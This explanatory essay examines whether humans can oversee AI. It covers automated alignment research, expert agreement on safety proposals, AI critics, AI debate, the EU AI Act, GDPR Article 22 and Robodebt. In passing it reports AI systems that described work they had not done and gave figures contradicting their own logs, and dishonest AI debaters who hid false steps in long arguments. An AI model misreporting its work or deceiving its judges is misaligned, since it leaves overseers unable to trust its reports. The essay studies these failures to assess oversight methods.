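In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic, mainly because he thinks much of the work can be tested. He separates research by the tools available to evaluate it, and the easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up" tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives examples such as making a model more resistant to users who try to talk it out of its rules. Anyone can read the resulting score, so people can delegate these tasks even to an AI they don't fully trust.

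Ordinary experimental science comes next in difficulty. Carlsmith thinks people have a decent record of evaluating it, and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve the remaining problems because they also want AI to do biology and physics. Conceptual research is the hardest kind, because neither experiments nor formal proofs help much and people have a worse record of evaluating it. But Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances.

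Carlsmith therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about which work is hard to check, but they disagree about how much of it people need before they can hand the research over to AI. The commercial argument is also limited, because a company that uses AI to design drugs learns of the AI's mistakes when the drugs fail in trials, whereas a company whose safety assessment is too optimistic may see nothing wrong for a long time. As frmsaul points out, people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

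AI has improved rapidly on tasks with a measurable score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments on eight AI research problems, each with a score for how well the result works. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score. With only eight problems, the margin of error is wide, ranging from slightly less computing than the expert used to less than a quarter as much.

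### Can experts tell good safety research from bad?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested judgement where no such score exists. An Anthropic model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the others. They spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

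The team then took pairs of proposals written for the same question and checked how often researchers who had not discussed them with each other preferred the same one. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

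Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion did not change that. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when the first researcher was very confident after the discussion, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons. Discussion seems to have helped people tell which of their opinions others would share, though the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance.

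Baig and colleagues limited their benchmark to the clearest cases, 92 pairs in which one researcher was very confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. This estimate is probably a little low, because they had to compare scores from people who used the scale differently. But since the pairs were chosen for being clear, we can infer little from it about the close decisions that researchers often face.

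It also measures agreement, and experts who agree can still be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones taught researchers more. Some disagreements arose because one person misread the text (17%), which more careful reading would fix, or didn't know about earlier work (9%). Others came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out (23%) or from different views of what makes a proposal valuable (21%), and more careful reading would not resolve those differences over value.

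The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and the other models did no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they couldn't discuss the proposals with anyone. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, which the researchers had been told not to do. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions.

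Some of the models that did no better than chance, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, were newer than Fable 5. With 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the newer models showed no sign of improvement, even though AI solved many famous mathematical problems that year. This is some evidence against the hope that AI trained on checkable tasks will also learn good judgement on uncheckable ones. However, the models may have judged the proposals well and the ten researchers may have judged them badly, and the test cannot rule this out.

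### AI critics

If people can't find the flaws in an AI's work, another AI might find them. People then have to check only whether each reported flaw is real, which is usually easier than searching for it.

OpenAI tested this in 2024 with a model trained to criticise computer code. Nat McAleese and colleagues paid people to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and trained the critic to describe them. It caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that weren't there. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it caught alone and raised fewer false alarms, so they helped mainly by lowering the wrongful correction rate.

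An AI critic can usefully report flaws that people can check for themselves, as a 2026 test at Carnegie Mellon University shows. Nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and wrote 135 papers, and one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, then judged them all. Inc. Russia reports that about 114 papers failed on scientific integrity. Most often, the AI system described work it had not done. Other papers gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. A person can confirm a contradiction like that by comparing a line of the paper with a line of the log, without knowing the science. On scientific quality, which takes expert judgement, human scientists agreed with GPT-6 Astra only about two-thirds of the time. GPT-6 Astra also found no violations in 11 of its own 15 papers, more than for any other system, and a different judge might not have agreed.

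A critic closely related to the AI it checks will tend to miss the same errors. It can also make people less careful. On the safety-related tasks, people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when they could see the critic's help.

### Debate between AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured version, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The argument is meant to narrow a large dispute to a point small enough for the person to settle. (Irving is also one of the institute's four authors.)

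Suppose two AIs debate the total of 1,024 invoices. The first gives a total, and the second says it is wrong. The first must then state a subtotal for each half of the invoices. The second chooses the half it disputes, and they repeat this until, after ten rounds, a single invoice is left. The judge only has to read that invoice and check ten additions. If the total is wrong, the second AI can always lead the judge to an error. In theory, a judge who can check only short arguments could use debate between perfect players to settle a far larger class of problems than NP.

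Real debaters may not be able to find the error in an opponent's argument. In experiments that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, dishonest debaters made arguments with so many steps that their opponents couldn't identify the false one, even though they knew the conclusion was false. Researchers have since proposed new rules to prevent this, but those rules depend on assumptions that may not hold for real AI systems.

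Debate between AIs has helped people judge answers in some experiments. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read, after two AIs that had read them argued for different answers. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But they lacked only information, and would have done well if they had read the stories. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate the same year with weaker AI models as judges, it helped much less consistently if the judge already had all the material. In a 2025 study of disputed claims about Covid-19, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people's judgments were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one.

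None of these questions resembles a safety assessment. The invoices add up to a total, so one wrong invoice makes the total wrong. In a safety assessment, one of the smaller questions might be how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Experts may disagree about that too, so splitting the problem helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that existing forms of debate lack a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. The judge could reach the right answer on every part and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion, as with the ten papers that share an assumption.

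They suggest testing debate and other aids on tasks that experts can judge but beginners can't. If beginners using these aids reach the experts' answers, the aids can make up for at least that gap in ability. The test requires experts who are reliably right, so it would be easier to run on medical scans or computer code than on the safety proposals, where the experts mostly couldn't agree.

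## What do laws ask of human overseers, and can people meet the demand?

Lawmakers have generally required human oversight without requiring anyone to test whether it works. The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses benefit claims or works as part of a medical device.

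### Article 14, clause by clause

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

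The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | People monitor a machine poorly when they also have other work |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings helped in some experiments but not in others |
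| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Explanations help mainly when they are easy to check |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override it | People override good advice as well as bad |
| (e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | A stop button only helps if somebody notices the problem in time |

Clause (b) names a well-documented weakness but requires only that people can stay aware of it. A provider could presumably comply by putting a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. But the pilots in the engine-fire experiment showed that awareness is not enough.

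*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a security camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

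The Act requires separate checks but doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict. Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both will confirm 1% of them when their errors are unrelated, but 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Searching a huge database of faces also tends to turn up lookalikes, just as the fingerprint search in the Mayfield case turned up a similar print.

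### When the duties apply

No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it days before the deadline. The official reason is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

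Older systems get more time to comply or are exempt. A credit-scoring system that is on the market before December 2027 does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that the people who work with their AI knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support this knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent, under a separate requirement.

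### When is human involvement "meaningful"?

An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, people can still demand that a human intervene and contest the result themselves.

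Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it meets tests shared by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, and the EU's data protection board. As the ICO summarised them in 2019, reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation instead of routinely applying it, and must have the authority and competence to reject it. The tests are meant to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by paying someone to press "approve".

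Courts have also looked at how much people actually contribute to decisions. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against the ride-hailing company Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts it had deactivated. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

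The ICO found similar problems when it examined how British employers use recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their managers made the decisions, but the evidence suggested that the decisions were solely automated. In one example, a manager was trained to review every candidate's score, but read the "green" applications and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated even though the manager clicked the button.

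Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that reviewers should apply its criteria to every decision, and that occasional spot checks are not enough. This closes the loophole of reviewing only a sample, but it can leave little time for each decision. A manager who has eight hours for 400 applications can spend 72 seconds on each. Reading only the 100 borderline ones would allow almost five minutes each, but the other 300 decisions would be automated.

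British employers can now choose the second option more easily. A reform that took effect in February 2026 replaced the general ban with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The EU may loosen Article 22 too. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's proposal would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition but made the exception for contracts easier to use. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October 2026. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament should have its own position by February. Negotiations will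 follow, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others required the human role to be meaningful. Green argued that all three approaches rely on oversight that, on the evidence, people mostly can't provide.

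Green's second objection is that such rules make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer its critics by saying a person makes the final decision. The public feels safer than it should, and the agency no longer has to show that the algorithm is good enough for the job.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to adopt an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

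The first objection is well supported, but it is too strong as a general claim. Professionals missed most planted errors in many experiments, yet law students caught most of the court assistant's mistakes when the assistant quoted the passages it relied on. The second objection is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would do without an oversight rule. The rule does harm if they would have dropped the algorithm, because it makes using the algorithm acceptable, but even a weak rule may help if they would have used it with no check.

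Green's test is also stricter than any the existing process had to pass. Human caseworkers make errors too, and few agencies have measured how many. An agency that waits years for proof might keep a worse system in the meantime. But there is good reason to demand more evidence before switching to software, because it can repeat the same mistake in every case, while caseworkers' mistakes vary more.

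### Accountability and appeal

People may also want oversight for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) lists accountability as well as reducing bias and error, because assigning oversight to particular people makes someone answerable. A person who loses a benefit may want an official to listen and give reasons, even if the decision stays the same.

These are good reasons to have a person available, but they don't require that person to approve every decision. Appeals serve the same purpose and can make much better use of a reviewer's time. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors but wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions. Suppose also that 40% of people who get a wrong decision appeal, as do 2% of those who get a correct one.

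| Per 1,000 decisions | Reviewing everything | Reviewing appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 39 |
| Errors put right | 30 | 12 |
| Errors introduced | 19 | fewer than 1 |
| Errors left | 39 | about 38 |

The reviewer achieves about the same result with 4% of the work, because about half of the appealed decisions are wrong. The reviewer could also spend longer on each case, and the person appealing may bring new evidence. However, I chose the appeal rates for illustration. Also, 30 of the people with wrong decisions never appeal, and they may be ill, poor or unable to follow the letter.

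Another reply to Green is that organisations can improve oversight, for example by making the AI's answers easier to check. Green could accept this and still ask organisations to show that oversight has improved before they rely on it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why neither case-by-case review nor appeals are enough when the rule itself is wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the government searched for people on welfare who had under-reported their earnings. It compared the income they had declared each fortnight with the annual figures employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the scheme could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt.

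But the benefits depended on what someone had actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she earned nothing, and she appears to owe money.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. Before Robodebt, officials tended to ask employers for wage records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. The online version of the scheme also raised many debts without an official examining them.

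Several people did catch the error. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department that the scheme was raising false debts. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings and continued the scheme. A judge later put the invalid debts, raised against about 433,000 people, at A$1.76 billion or more.

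Adding a person to approve each debt might have changed little. Reviewers told to check that the software applied the averaging rule correctly would usually have found that it did. The scheme lacked a way for someone who had found the error to stop the whole process.

Article 14 might not have applied either. The AI Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and averaging is simple arithmetic. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI, but the rights it gives individuals apply to one decision at a time.

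### Who takes the blame?

A rule that puts a person in charge of a machine also makes that person easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the crumple zone of a car protects the driver in a crash.

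A fatal crash in Arizona shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause, but they also blamed Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to address operators' complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

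The operator was at fault for looking away, so the blame wasn't entirely misplaced. Such cases would be easier to judge if companies knew how often careful operators miss the same kind of failure. If trained colleagues in the same conditions miss 40% of planted errors, one more miss is better explained by the job than by the person who made it. The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers rather than on individual employees, but it doesn't stop a company from disciplining the employee whose name is on the approval.

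### What a rule based on the evidence would require

Review reduces harm only if *w* · *e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, *f* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, and *w* is how many times as harmful a missed error is as a wrongful correction. Testing whether an arrangement meets this condition takes estimates of all four, so a useful rule would start by requiring deployers to measure *e*, *c* and *f* and to justify their value for *w*.

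A medium-sized agency could do this. If twenty caseworkers each receive five planted errors, the agency has 100 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. With a sample of 1,000 correct decisions, it could estimate a wrongful correction rate of 2% to within about one point. These estimates apply to the team, not to each caseworker. The planted errors must include difficult ones.

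The measured rates also apply only to the pace at which reviewers were working, so an agency that doubles their caseload should have to measure again. Because skills can fade, reviewers should occasionally handle cases without the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, similarly calls for structured practice without the system and for rules that require people to show they can override it. The evidence for regular practice is weaker than the article suggests, so a periodic test is easier to justify than a fixed number of practice hours.

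Existing rules require some of this.

| Requirement | AI Act, once it applies | GDPR and regulators' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured catch and wrongful correction rates | Not explicitly | No |
| Minimum time per case | No, only "necessary support" | No |
| Competence | Yes, but no regular test without the AI | Yes, but no regular test without the AI |
| Power to refuse the AI's answer | Yes | Yes |
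| Records | System logs for at least six months | The ICO's draft asks for a record of the person's involvement |

The ICO came closest to asking for measurement in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. But how often reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how many of its errors they catch, because even a perfect reviewer nearly always agrees with a reliable system.

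The AI Act requires providers to state how accurate the system is, but not how accurate the system and the person checking it are together. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. It doesn't say that providers must prove this with test results, but a technical standard or a court could interpret "effectively" to require it.

Some professions already have stricter rules. Many airports set a minimum hit rate for screeners on projected threats. In the United States, radiologists must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified for breast screening, and airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. The rules for radiologists and pilots require practice but don't measure skill, so a radiologist who has come to rely on the software could still meet the requirement by reading enough mammograms.
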